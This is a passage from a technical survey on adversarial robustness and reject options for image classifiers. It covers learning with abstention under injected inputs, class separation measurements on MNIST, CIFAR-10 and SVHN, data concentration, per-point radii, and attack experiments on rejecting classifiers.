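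The lowest achievable rates depend on the VC dimension d of C, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in C can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for thresholds on a line and 2 for intervals. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Rejectron keeps both rates below √(d/n) with high probability. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, this bound is 1%, while ordinary learning without an attacker achieves d/n, or 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can do better than √(d/n), and that the learner needs roughly as many unlabelled test inputs as labelled training examples.

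Label errors make this much harder. If even the best classifier in C may be wrong on a share η of both the training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that both rates stay below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this bound is 5%.

Rejectron also has to repeatedly find the classifier in C with the fewest errors on a dataset, which can be intractable. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) instead fits a classifier by polynomial regression, then runs a filter on the training and test inputs to decide what to reject. A simpler option would be to reject the whole test set when it looks too different from the training data. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to rejecting individual inputs if the learner has to succeed for every training distribution. It is an open question whether the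 equivalence holds for one fixed training distribution.

### Inputs injected into a stream

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a learner that must answer each input before the next arrives. In each of T rounds, the attacker either lets through a natural input, drawn at random from a distribution D, or injects any input at all. The learner labels the input or rejects it (⊥), then sees the correct label, even if the input was injected. The correct labels come from a function f in a known class. The attacker can inject any number of inputs, and the learner never finds out which ones were injected. A wrong label always counts as an error, while a rejection counts as an error only if the input was natural.

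*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this accounting makes sense. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work early. A wrong guess wastes time, but a processor that abstains only waits, as it would if it never guessed. Losing that speed-up matters for ordinary programs but not for an attacker's.

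Suppose f answers A below an unknown threshold and B above it. If a learner must always answer, an attacker can make it err repeatedly by injecting inputs from the range where the threshold might still lie. A learner that rejects everything in that range never makes a mistake, and it rejects few natural inputs. Of the first n natural inputs, only the two nearest the threshold, one on each side, could fall in the undecided range if they arrived last, so the learner rejects the nth with probability at most 2/n. Over a million rounds, the expected number of natural inputs rejected is therefore at most about 28. Injected inputs don't weaken this bound, because they can only narrow the range further.

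On the number line from earlier, this learner ends up answering A up to about 1 and B from about 3, and it rejects the same gap as Classifier 3. It answers only when all classifiers that fit the data agree, so every label it gives is guaranteed to be correct. This makes it a reliable learner. If the attacker moves inputs by up to η and the original input's label counts as the correct one, reliability requires all classifiers that fit the data to agree on a single label throughout the region within η of the received input. With η = 0.5, the learner can answer A only up to 0.5 and B only from 3.5, so it rejects half of the natural inputs.

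Waiting for complete agreement doesn't work for richer classes. If f may be 1 on two separate intervals, a tiny undiscovered interval could lie almost anywhere, and the learner would reject nearly everything. Goel and colleagues therefore let the learner guess when a wrong guess would rule out many possibilities. Blanchard and colleagues improved the method. Let V be the set of classifiers that are still possible, and let ρₖ(V) be the probability that V can label k fresh natural inputs in every possible way. The learner tracks

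Θ(V) = Σ βᵏρₖ(V), summed over k from 0 to d

where β is a number chosen in advance. For each new input, it computes Θ for the classifiers in V that answer A and for those that answer B. If both values exceed ¾Θ(V), it rejects. Otherwise it gives the label with the larger value. After a mistake, only the group with the smaller value remains, so Θ falls by at least a quarter. Θ starts no higher than (1 + β)ᵈ and can't fall below 1, which limits the number of mistakes:

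mistakes ≤ d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

The learner rejects a natural input with probability at most 2/β, so setting β = T gives at most two such rejections on average. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes, even against an attacker who adapts to its answers. Goel and colleagues' original bounds allow about 1,400 mistakes and 60 rejections.

The learner must know D to compute ρₖ. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that knowing D makes a large difference even when d = 1. In its construction, inputs are the nodes of a tree, and f answers 1 along one hidden path from the root and 0 everywhere else. The attacker divides the T rounds into about √T blocks. In each block, all inputs are children of one node on the path, and only one of those roughly √T children has label 1. The inputs in one randomly chosen block are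 natural and the attacker injects all the others, but the learner cannot tell which block is natural. Rejecting a natural input is an error, so each rejection is wrong with probability about 1/√T. If the learner answers, it is wrong with a probability of the same order until the child with label 1 appears. Over T rounds, the expected number of errors is therefore on the order of √T.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extend this to a trade-off. For any α between 0 and 1, some attacker forces either T^α/32 expected mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 expected rejections of natural inputs. Over a million rounds, one choice of α gives 50 mistakes or about 312 rejections. For a class with d = 1, a learner that knew D would make at most 48 mistakes and two rejections. They also gave the first learner that works for every class with finite VC dimension when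 D is unknown, but its bounds were well above the trade-off's limit. Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap in November 2026 for attackers who fix their injections in advance.

The main upper bounds from 2026, ignoring constant factors, are:

| Setting | Mistakes | Natural inputs rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| D known, adaptive attacker | d log T | 2 | Blanchard and colleagues |
| D unknown, injections fixed in advance | T^α | d · T^(1−α) | Blanchard and colleagues |
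| D unknown, adaptive attacker, linear classifiers with p features | T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T | p⁵ · T^(1−α) · log⁵ T | Blanchard and colleagues |
| Same, by another method | T^α · p log(pT) | T^(1−α) + p² log p · log² T | Montasser |

The third row is informative only for extremely long streams. With ten features and a million rounds, p⁵ log⁵ T is about 50 billion, far more than the number of rounds. The last row comes from *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026). With α = 1/3, its formulas give about 16,000 mistakes and 54,000 rejections for the same stream.

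Montasser also covers noisy labels. The only earlier analysis of them, Heinzler's *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), dealt with thresholds and random label errors, whereas Montasser lets the attacker choose every label. The method combines many pairs of classifiers, each enclosing a possible f from below and above. A pair gives a label where its two classifiers agree and rejects elsewhere, and pairs that give wrong labels lose influence. Both kinds of error can then grow as slowly as T^(2/3), apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the class. However, the bound on mistakes covers only those in excess of the best single classifier's mistakes in the class. If the attacker's labels make that classifier wrong on 20% of inputs, the learner may be wrong that often too.

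### Comparison with guarantees at a fixed radius

The last two settings, from Goldwasser and colleagues and from Goel and colleagues, can allow arbitrary inputs because the correct label is that of the input the classifier receives. At a fixed radius, no classifier can be adversary-free if the attacker can move a natural input of class A onto one of class B, such as from 1 to 3.5 on the number line. In the last two settings, B is the correct label at 3.5, so the distance between the classes doesn't limit which attackers they can allow. Their guarantees also cover small changes, as long as f gives the altered input the same label as the original.

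These guarantees are weaker than certificates in other ways. A certificate with radius ε protects a particular input, while Rejectron's guarantee allows a share of errors across a batch, and the attacker can influence which inputs are misclassified. At an error rate of 1%, a batch of 10,000 inputs may contain 100 wrong labels, all on the inputs that matter most to the attacker. These guarantees also let a classifier reject any altered input without penalty, even an image in which a single pixel value has changed by 1/255. Chen and colleagues' objection to leaving such rejections unpenalized therefore applies in full.

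The assumption about f is also hard to meet for images. A network that can memorize any two-class labelling of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000. If C consists of such networks, √(d/n) is at least 1, and Rejectron's bound does not rule out errors on every test input. A certificate at a fixed radius requires no assumption about the VC dimension because it applies to the outputs of one trained network.

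## Measurements of the distance between classes in image datasets

The class separation s is the smallest distance between two natural inputs of different classes. It limits the robustness radius of any classifier that labels every natural input correctly. In most image datasets where researchers have measured s, it is at least three times the usual attack radius, but the robustness radii of trained networks are far below the limit.

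### How class separation limits the radii

Suppose a classifier labels every natural input correctly. Let t be its strict local radius around natural inputs, u its local radius with rejection allowed, and g its global radius with ⊥. Take two natural inputs a and b of different classes that are exactly s apart, and move along the straight line from a to b. Every input on the first stretch of length t must get a's label, and every input on the last stretch of length t must get b's label. The ends of these two stretches are s − 2t apart and have different labels, so global robustness requires:

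2t + g < s

An attacker who starts at a reaches an input with b's label after moving s − t, so:

u < s − t

Both arguments rely on inputs existing at every distance along the line, as they do in any normed space, including those with the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. The inequalities also hold for 8-bit images under ℓ∞ when all the distances are integer multiples of 1/255.

A simple classifier comes as close to both limits as we like. It accepts an input only if some natural input lies within t of it, and returns that natural input's label. The label is unambiguous if 2t < s. Two accepted inputs with different labels are each within t of natural inputs that are at least s apart, so they are at least s − 2t apart. Similarly, an attacker who starts from a natural input must move at least s − t to get a wrong label.

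The three classifiers on the number line are all at the limit, because 2t + g equals the class separation of 2 for each. Their strict radii (t) are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their global radii (g) are 0, 1 and 2, respectively. At the limit, a designer can increase the strict radius only by reducing the global radius by twice as much.

If a classifier has strict radius t at x and global radius g, then u is at least t + g at x. This is because, for any input z within t + g of x, moving from z towards x by at most g reaches an input within t of x. The classifier gives that input x's label, so it must give z the same label or ⊥.

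The graded definition from Chen and colleagues requires the correct label within αε of a natural input, and the correct label or ⊥ up to ε. Setting t = αε and u = ε in the second inequality gives:

(1 + α)ε < s

ε must stay below s/2 at α = 1, but only below s at α = 0. This difference is the factor of two that Tramèr proves for individual classifiers.

### Distances in pixel space

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ separation between classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine classes). For every training and test image, they found the closest training image of a different class, using an exact search rather than a faster approximate one.

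The table gives the smallest distances they found. The last three columns give the results of the formulas when s is the training-set distance and t is the usual attack radius.

| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Limit on t (s/2) | Limit on g | Limit on u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 0.537 | 0.637 |
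| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 0.150 | 0.181 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.170 | 0.175 |

For CIFAR-10, a classifier that gives the correct label everywhere within 0.031 of these images can have any global radius below 0.150. In steps of 1/255, the separation is 54 and the strict radius is 8, so the global radius can be up to 37.

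The classes in SVHN are much closer together, with a separation of 24 steps, so a strict radius of 8 limits the global radius to 7. If an attacker can change pixel values by 16 steps, no classifier can meet the graded definition when α is 0.5 or more.

Yang and colleagues removed a few images before computing these minima. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5. They deleted both copies, as well as a clearly mislabelled image from another very close pair. In Restricted ImageNet, they removed two very noisy images and three pairs of duplicates in which one copy was labelled as a cat and the other as a dog.

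With the duplicates left in, s is 0 for both datasets, and no classifier can label every image correctly, with or without an attack. Removing the duplicates seems fair, because an image can't be both a 1 and a 5. It also affects few images, only three of SVHN's 73,257. But s is a minimum, so a few bad images can determine it, and deleting the closest pairs raises it.

*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) measured CIFAR-10 again with the training and test sets combined and got 0.211765, the same 54 steps. Yang and colleagues hadn't compared test images with each other, so this rules out a closer pair among them. Siedel and colleagues used half the separation, 27 steps, as the level of random noise in a robustness test, reasoning that a classifier can in principle avoid any loss of accuracy at that level. Classifiers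 withstand random noise much more easily than an attack of the same size.

Classes in some datasets are closer together. Risse and colleagues found an ℓ∞ separation of only 0.07 in a dataset of German traffic signs. A strict radius of 8/255 for these images would leave a global radius of less than about 0.007, or roughly 2/255. For such data, a global definition needs either a tiny radius or an exception that lets some classes touch.

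They also measured ℓ2 distances, and the smallest were 3.03 for MNIST, 3.61 for CIFAR-10 and 5.24 for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Some radii in the literature exceed these distances. Leino and colleagues' MNIST network has a global radius of 3.16, so it can't label both digits in the closest pair correctly. This limit accounts for very little of the 37% of test digits that the network rejects or mislabels, since most digits are much farther from other classes. One of the CIFAR-10 detectors that Tramèr examined was claimed to be robust at 4.0, which also exceeds the smallest distance for that dataset.

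At smaller radii, the distance between the closest pair of images from different classes explains even less of the robust error. Half that ℓ2 distance is 1.8 for CIFAR-10, but the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had only 30% robust accuracy at a radius of 1.45.

If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, a classifier that never rejects must fail on at least one of them at radius ε. One such pair rules out perfect robustness, and counting pairs with no image in common gives a minimum number of errors. For example, if a sample has 2,000 images from each of two classes and contains 200 such pairs with no image in common, the classifier must fail on at least 200 of the 4,000 images, or 5%. With rejection allowed, only pairs within ε of each other force an error.

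*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) computes bounds on the unavoidable error for pairs of classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images per class. Under the ℓ∞ distance, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were of little interest. Under the ℓ2 distance, networks trained to resist attacks made more errors than the bounds require when the changes to the images were fairly large. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, describes similar calculations for MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which the minimum risk was also lower than the risk of the best defences.

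### Why separated classes admit a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are separated, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest natural input of each class, outputs the closest class, and never rejects.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. A natural input x of class A is at distance 0 from class A and at least s from every other class. If an attacker moves x by less than s/2, each of these distances changes by less than s/2. The distance to class A is then below s/2 and the others are above it, so the answer stays A. On the number line, this rule produces Classifier 1.

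The class scores in this construction are distances divided by s/2, so moving an input by a distance d changes each score by at most 2d/s. Yang and colleagues call such a function locally Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change near the data has a fixed limit. The scores therefore satisfy the Reluplex definition's bound on the change in output, with β = 2ε/s at radius ε.

The rule for turning bounded scores into a globally robust classifier therefore applies here. Suppose the classifier answers only if the closest class is nearer than every other class by more than g. This difference in distance is at least s at a natural input, and a change of size t can reduce it by at most 2t. The classifier still answers correctly after the change if 2t + g < s, the same limit as before.

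Class separation doesn't determine what a classifier should do with unfamiliar inputs such as static, since two classifiers that treat static differently both approach the limit. One accepts only inputs near the data, so it rejects static. The other compares distances to the classes and would label most images of static, because almost any image is closer to one class than to the others.

### Why trained networks have smaller margins

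The theorem does not provide a way to train such a classifier. In Yang and colleagues' 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network labelled 93.81% of test images correctly, but none after attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. The most robust network they trained without further changes used TRADES, a method that penalizes large changes in the scores near training images. It labelled 84.46% correctly without attacks and 48.58% with them. The true robust accuracies may be lower, since the attack may have missed some adversarial examples. A stronger attack reduced the 48.58% to 46.05%.

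The same TRADES network did much better on training images, withstanding the attack on about 91% of them. Yang and colleagues also trained networks with the test images included, to find out whether a standard architecture could represent a robust classifier. On CIFAR-10, such a network labelled all the test images correctly and withstood the attack on 99.99% of them. These results don't measure how well the network would classify new images, since it was trained on the test images, but they show that the architecture isn't what limits robustness on these images. The margins that the networks learn around their training images don't extend to new images.

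Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, helped in some cases. On CIFAR-10, it raised the TRADES network's robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%, but slightly lowered the robust accuracy of a network trained directly on attacked images, from 43.51% to 43.07%.

The classifier in the existence proof needs the distance to every natural input of each class, but a real system only has the training set. This may be why new images are hard to classify robustly. A new image of a cat is at some distance p > 0 from the nearest training image of a cat. If the nearest training image of another class is at distance q, a nearest-neighbour rule guarantees robustness only within a radius of (q − p)/2, and guarantees none if q ≤ p.

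Another of their experiments suggests that this is common on CIFAR-10. They assigned the labels at random and measured the separation again. If an image's closest neighbours mostly belonged to its own class, random labels would put many of them into other classes, and the average distance to the nearest image with a different label would drop noticeably. This distance fell from 0.990 to 0.902 on MNIST, but only from 0.479 to 0.476 on CIFAR-10.

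Yang and colleagues emphasize the minimum distances, which did shrink a lot with random labels (from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10), and conclude that different classes are much farther apart than images within a class. That holds for the closest pairs, but the averages suggest that for typical photographs, ℓ∞ distance carries little information about the class. A classifier has to use something else to identify the class, and the separation between classes doesn't guarantee that what it learns will be robust.

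Changing the data can change robustness as well. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. It measures the distance between classes as the average of the smallest 10% of ℓ2 distances, rather than the minimum. Raising the saturation of CIFAR-10 images, which here means pushing each pixel value towards 0 or 1, moved the classes farther apart. Distance and robust accuracy were strongly correlated across the altered versions, with some exceptions. For example, the original MNIST digits were slightly more robust than a blurred version whose classes were farther apart, so distance can't fully explain the differences in robustness.

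### How large a network must be near the limit

Robustness close to s/2 may also require a larger network. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, ask how many parameters a network needs to label N training points correctly along with everything within t of each. The answer depends on the ratio

ρ = t / (s/2)

which is 0 for ordinary memorization and 1 at the limit. A network with continuous outputs can't reach exactly 1, because the regions around two points of different classes would touch.

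For inputs with d values, some constructed datasets require at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d) units in the first layer. In ℓ∞, they require min(N − 1, d) units once ρ exceeds 1/2. For such a dataset of CIFAR-10's size (N = 50,000 and d = 3,072), the first layer needs about 270 units at the usual radius, where ρ is about 0.3. Beyond a radius of 0.053, where ρ exceeds 1/2, it needs 3,072 units and therefore has at least 9.4 million weights.

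The bound counts the outputs of the first layer, and image networks have many of these, so it is less of an obstacle than it may seem. For example, a convolutional layer that applies 16 small filters across a 32 by 32 image has 16,384 outputs.

For ℓ2 and all but small values of ρ, the proven upper bound on the number of parameters needed is on the order of Nd²ρ⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. With CIFAR-10's values of N and d, this is about 470 billion near ρ = 1. For very small ρ, robust memorization needs almost no more parameters than ordinary memorization, but the proof covers only ratios up to 1/(5N√d), which is about 0.00000007 for CIFAR-10.

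The true requirement lies between these bounds. The bounds are for the hardest possible datasets, and real images may be much easier. The results apply to training points and to networks that always answer, so they don't show how robust a network would be on new images or how much a reject option might reduce the required size.

### Whether the measured separation is the real one

All of these measurements come from finite samples, but s depends on every natural input. Adding images to a sample can lower the minimum distance between classes but never raise it, so a sample overstates the separation across all natural inputs unless it contains the closest pair. Consistent with this, Risse and colleagues found an ℓ∞ separation of 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.88 for MNIST using 10,000 images, while the separations for the full training sets are smaller, at 0.212 and 0.737.

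None of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images lies within 0.062, twice the usual radius, of a training image from another class. If the test images are an independent random sample, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.03% of new images lie that close to a training image from another class. This bound does not cover the distance between two new images. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so a system that processes millions of images may well encounter a much closer pair from different classes.

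Yang and colleagues accept that the full supports may be closer together, but argue that close images are rare enough not to appear in the test sets. They also point out that standard datasets are "quite clean", with few dogs that look like cats. This fairly defends their main claim that benchmark results don't demonstrate an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. It is weaker support for an adversary-free classifier in use, because natural inputs then include ambiguous photographs and s may be 0, as with handwriting that varies gradually from 5s to 3s.

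### Pixel distance and what people see

An ℓ∞ separation of 0.212 guarantees only that any two CIFAR-10 images of different classes differ by at least 54 steps in at least one of their 3,072 values. Because a large difference in one value is enough, Siedel and colleagues expect large ℓ∞ separations in image data.

The distances also depend on brightness. Halving every pixel value halves all the distances between images, including s. People would still recognize the images, but an attacker's change of up to 8 steps per value would be twice as large relative to s. This may be one reason why the measured distances between traffic sign classes are so small, if some of the photographs are dark.

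A large s does not protect against changes that are large in pixel distance but hard to see, like those in *Breaking certified defenses*.

A more awkward problem is that a small change to an image can alter its true class. The separation s doesn't account for this because it compares natural inputs only with each other. Let h be the smallest distance from a natural input to any image, natural or not, that a person would put in a different class. Then h can't exceed s, because s is the distance between two natural inputs in different classes, but h could be much smaller. A classifier with a strict radius above h must misclassify some images.

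Erasing ten fully inked pixels from an MNIST image changes it by √10, or about 3.16, in ℓ2 distance, and removing a short stroke may be enough to turn a 7 into a 1. That distance is roughly the smallest measured between two natural digits of different classes. In ℓ∞, the same change has size 1, the maximum, so any limit below 1 rules it out.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, distinguish two definitions. The usual one compares the classifier's answer with the true class of the original image, and the other compares it with the true class of the altered image. The two agree only when the change preserves the true class, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say small changes nearly always do. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often changes alter the true class, so their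 figures show how large a radius the labels in a dataset permit, but not how large it should be.

Larger perturbations can make an image's class unclear, which is a reason to allow rejection at larger radii. If nobody can say whether a half-erased 7 is still a 7, ⊥ is a better output than either digit. The graded definition can handle such cases by keeping αε below the smallest change that might alter the class and allowing rejection beyond αε.

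### Concentration of the data

Theorists have also studied what data must look like for any robust classifier to exist. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) proves that, for large enough images, nearly every image in a class that doesn't dominate the space of possible images is close to some image outside that class, relative to the typical distance between two random images. The theorem covers all possible images, not only natural ones, so it need not conflict with the measured separation.

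But almost all of those images look like static, and a classifier needs robustness only around natural inputs. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) describes how this robustness depends on whether each class is concentrated, or "localized", meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a set with a tiny volume.

They prove that some concentration is necessary. Suppose an attacker can change any k of an image's n values as much as they like, and a classifier without a reject option has a robust risk of at most δ. Then at least one class has a share of 1 − δ or more of its probability in a set whose volume is at most

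C · exp(−k²/n)

where the whole space has volume 1 and C depends on how much of the space gets that class's label. With many dimensions, almost every image lies within reach of any region that isn't very small. The images out of reach of all other labels therefore occupy little volume, yet a robust classifier must have nearly all of the class there. For k = 100, n = 3,072 and a label that covers half the space, the bound is about 0.08. An earlier paper by the same group proves a similar result for ℓ2.

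This condition is easy to meet. In 3,072 dimensions, a cube with sides of 0.9 fills only about 10^−141 of the unit cube's volume, so even inputs spread evenly over the smaller cube meet it. Concentration also doesn't ensure that classes are separated, since two classes could occupy the same tiny set.

Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation requirement, which gives a sufficient condition for a robust classifier to exist under any distance. Each class must have a set that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier then exists with a robust risk of at most δ + γ at radius ε. The proof constructs it by assigning each class's label to all points within ε of that class's set, except where these regions overlap.

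Yang and colleagues' theorem is nearly the special case where δ and γ are both 0. The more general version is more realistic because it allows a small share of images to be ambiguous or mislabelled. Such images would reduce the strict minimum distance between classes to 0.

With a reject option, ε can replace 2ε in the condition. The classifier accepts an input only if it lies in one class's set and is more than ε from every other class's set. An attacker who starts from an accepted natural input then can't reach another class's set, and the robust risk with detection is again at most δ + γ.

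Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images are concentrated and how concentration changes with resolution. They took photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated images, and scaled the images in each collection down to several sizes. For each class, they estimated the volume of a box around its images. When the volume is written as e^(−λn), a larger λ means stronger concentration. For the seed photographs, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96.

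The estimates required at least 30,000 images per class, but there were only 300 originals for each type of seed. The researchers generated the rest by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering, so the exact volumes depend on those choices. Still, the measured λ is thousands of times too large for an older theorem, which implied that adversarial examples were unavoidable, to give a useful bound. The bound is useful only when λ is less than π times the mean squared change per pixel value, which was around 0.0001 or less in the experiments.

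Stronger concentration doesn't seem to have helped trained networks. Attacks on 16 models at each resolution measured the mean squared change that was enough to fool a model on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. For the most robust model, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for the food images and more than 20 for the AI-generated images as the resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400.

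The result depends heavily on the distance measure. For a given mean squared change per value, ℓ2 distance grows with the square root of the number of values, and the larger images have 39 times as many. For the food photographs, the ℓ2 change needed to fool the most robust model rose from about 2.0 to 5.2.

Mean squared change is the better measure to compare with class separation. Two photographs differ by roughly the same mean squared amount at any resolution, so their ℓ2 distance grows with the square root of the number of values. If s also grows this way, the networks use a smaller part of the available separation at higher resolutions, even though their ℓ2 radius is larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues didn't measure s, and they consider it generally intractable to check whether the full distribution of real images meets the combined condition. They do not determine whether the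 geometry of the data or the design of neural networks is responsible.

### Radii that vary with the data

A single radius for the whole dataset has to be small enough for the closest pair of images from different classes. On CIFAR-10, an image's nearest neighbour from another class is 0.479 away on average, more than twice the minimum, so most images could have a radius larger than s/2.

*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) gives an example with four points in a plane. On the left, two points of different classes are 0.2 apart, and on the right two others are 1.1 apart. A horizontal boundary halfway between the left pair achieves the best possible uniform radius, 0.1. But it also passes 0.1 from one of the points on the right, where a distance of 0.55 was possible. A test at radius 0.1 can't distinguish this boundary from one that stays 0.55 from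 both points on the right.

One proposal gives each data point its own radius, equal to a constant c times the distance to the nearest point with a different label. If c is at most 1/2, regions with different labels can't overlap, because neither point's radius can exceed half the distance between the two points. With c = 1/2, the average radius on CIFAR-10's training images would be about 0.24, compared with 0.106 for a uniform radius.

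A classifier with a reject option can use this scheme by accepting only inputs inside these regions. With c = 1/4, if an image's nearest neighbour from another class is 0.479 away, the classifier labels the image correctly after any change of up to 0.12, and the inputs it accepts around that image are at least 0.24 from any accepted input with a different label. For the closest pair of images from different classes, these distances are 0.053 and 0.106. The ordinary global radius depends only on this closest pair.

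Chowdhury and Urner also show how to choose a uniform radius when a few inputs lie close to another class. They define the margin rate as the share of natural inputs within a distance r of the decision boundary of a classifier that is as accurate as possible and labels inputs outside the support by their nearest natural input. If the margin rate at r is at most 1%, the classifier with the lowest robust risk at r is at most one percentage point less accurate than the best possible classifier. They also construct data on which the most robust and the most accurate classifiers disagree on half of all inputs if r is even slightly too large.

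Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, replace the balls around natural inputs with regions of any shape. The region around a natural input x contains every input that is closer to x than to any natural input of another class. For example, if the natural inputs are the numbers 1 and 3, and they belong to different classes, the region around 1 extends upwards to 2. A classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest natural input is robust on all of these regions and loses no accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on regions that are strictly larger around every natural input.

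Some simple methods approach this classifier as the training set grows. A vote among the k nearest training examples does so if k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples but much more slowly than the number itself. With a smaller k, the vote can be accurate on natural inputs but not reliable enough across a whole region.

*Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) restricts the attacker instead. Starting from a data point x, the attacker may move up to ε, but only within x's Voronoi cell, the set of inputs closer to x than to any other data point. With data points at 0.5, 1, 3 and 3.5 on the number line, an attacker who starts at 1 must stay between 0.75 and 2, however large ε is. No data point can then count as an adversarial example of another, so accuracy and robustness on the training data don't conflict for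 any ε.

If ε is less than half the smallest distance between any two data points, this attacker is the same as the ordinary one. As ε grows without limit, the cells cover almost the whole space, and Kim, Parviainen and Malde call robustness in this limit "global". They prove that, apart from ties, the only classifier with a perfect score on the training data is the one that gives each input the label of the nearest data point. Their measure therefore rewards agreement with a nearest-neighbour rule. This is a questionable goal for photographs if an image's closest neighbours are often from other classes.

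These variable radii describe how much robustness the data permit at each point, but a real attacker's power doesn't shrink where classes are close together. If some images of different classes are only 10/255 apart, a classifier can have the largest possible radius around every image and still fail against changes of 8/255. A reject option lets it avoid wrong labels on those images, because they are more than 8/255 apart, but it has to output ⊥ for many slightly altered versions of them.

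## Attack experiments on trained classifiers that reject

Class separation shows how robust a classifier could be, but researchers usually measure how robust a trained classifier is by attacking it. If the classifier can reject inputs, an attacker can try to get a wrong label accepted or to make the classifier return ⊥ on an input it would otherwise label correctly. Most experiments test only the first kind of attack, and a classifier with one of the best results in those experiments can have one of the worst when the second is also tested.

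### What an attack can prove

Suppose an attack changes a natural input by a distance of 0.02, and the classifier accepts and mislabels the result. If the classifier labels the natural input correctly, its margin there is at most 0.02. The altered input refutes any claim that the classifier is robust at that natural input with a radius of 0.02 or more. A search that finds nothing gives no bound on the margin, because a better search might succeed at the same radius.

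In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues estimated margins this way for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on 19 networks. Their attack looked for the closest input with a different label, so each distance it found is an upper bound on the true margin. They checked the results against AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The two estimates of robust accuracy differed by 1.3 percentage points on average. This agreement supports the margin estimates, but both methods can miss the same vulnerable images.

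Ngnawé and colleagues wanted a quick way to flag natural images within 8/255 of the decision boundary. The difference between a network's two highest scores worked well for most of the networks. For one of the best, a threshold that caught 95% of these vulnerable images also flagged 13% of the others, but for the worst it flagged 83% of the others. Rejecting every flagged image would mean rejecting more than a third of unaltered images, even with the better network. The researchers did not test inputs crafted to mislead this difference, which they left to future work.

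The share of test images that withstand every attack tried is an upper bound on robust accuracy on the test set. One defence can therefore score higher than another simply because the attack on it was weaker. Adaptive attacks, which account for the rejection rule, reduce this risk but don't remove it.

### Rejecting inputs near the decision boundary

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, tested a rule that rejects every input within a distance γ of the decision boundary of an adversarially trained network. Like the defence by Chen and colleagues, their system only approximates this distance check. It attacks each input and returns ⊥ if the attack finds a point within γ that the network labels differently.

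They measured two kinds of error. The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier mislabels or rejects. The adversarial error is the share of images for which an attacker can get a wrong label accepted. Let F(r) be the share of images whose distance to the boundary is less than r, counting the distance as negative if the network mislabels the image. With an exact boundary check:

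natural error = F(γ)

adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ)

The second line follows from the earlier argument about rejected bands, because an attacker has to cross both the boundary and the far half of the band. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, the results were:

| Threshold γ | Unaltered images labelled correctly | Rejected | Mislabelled | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never rejects) | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
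| 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |

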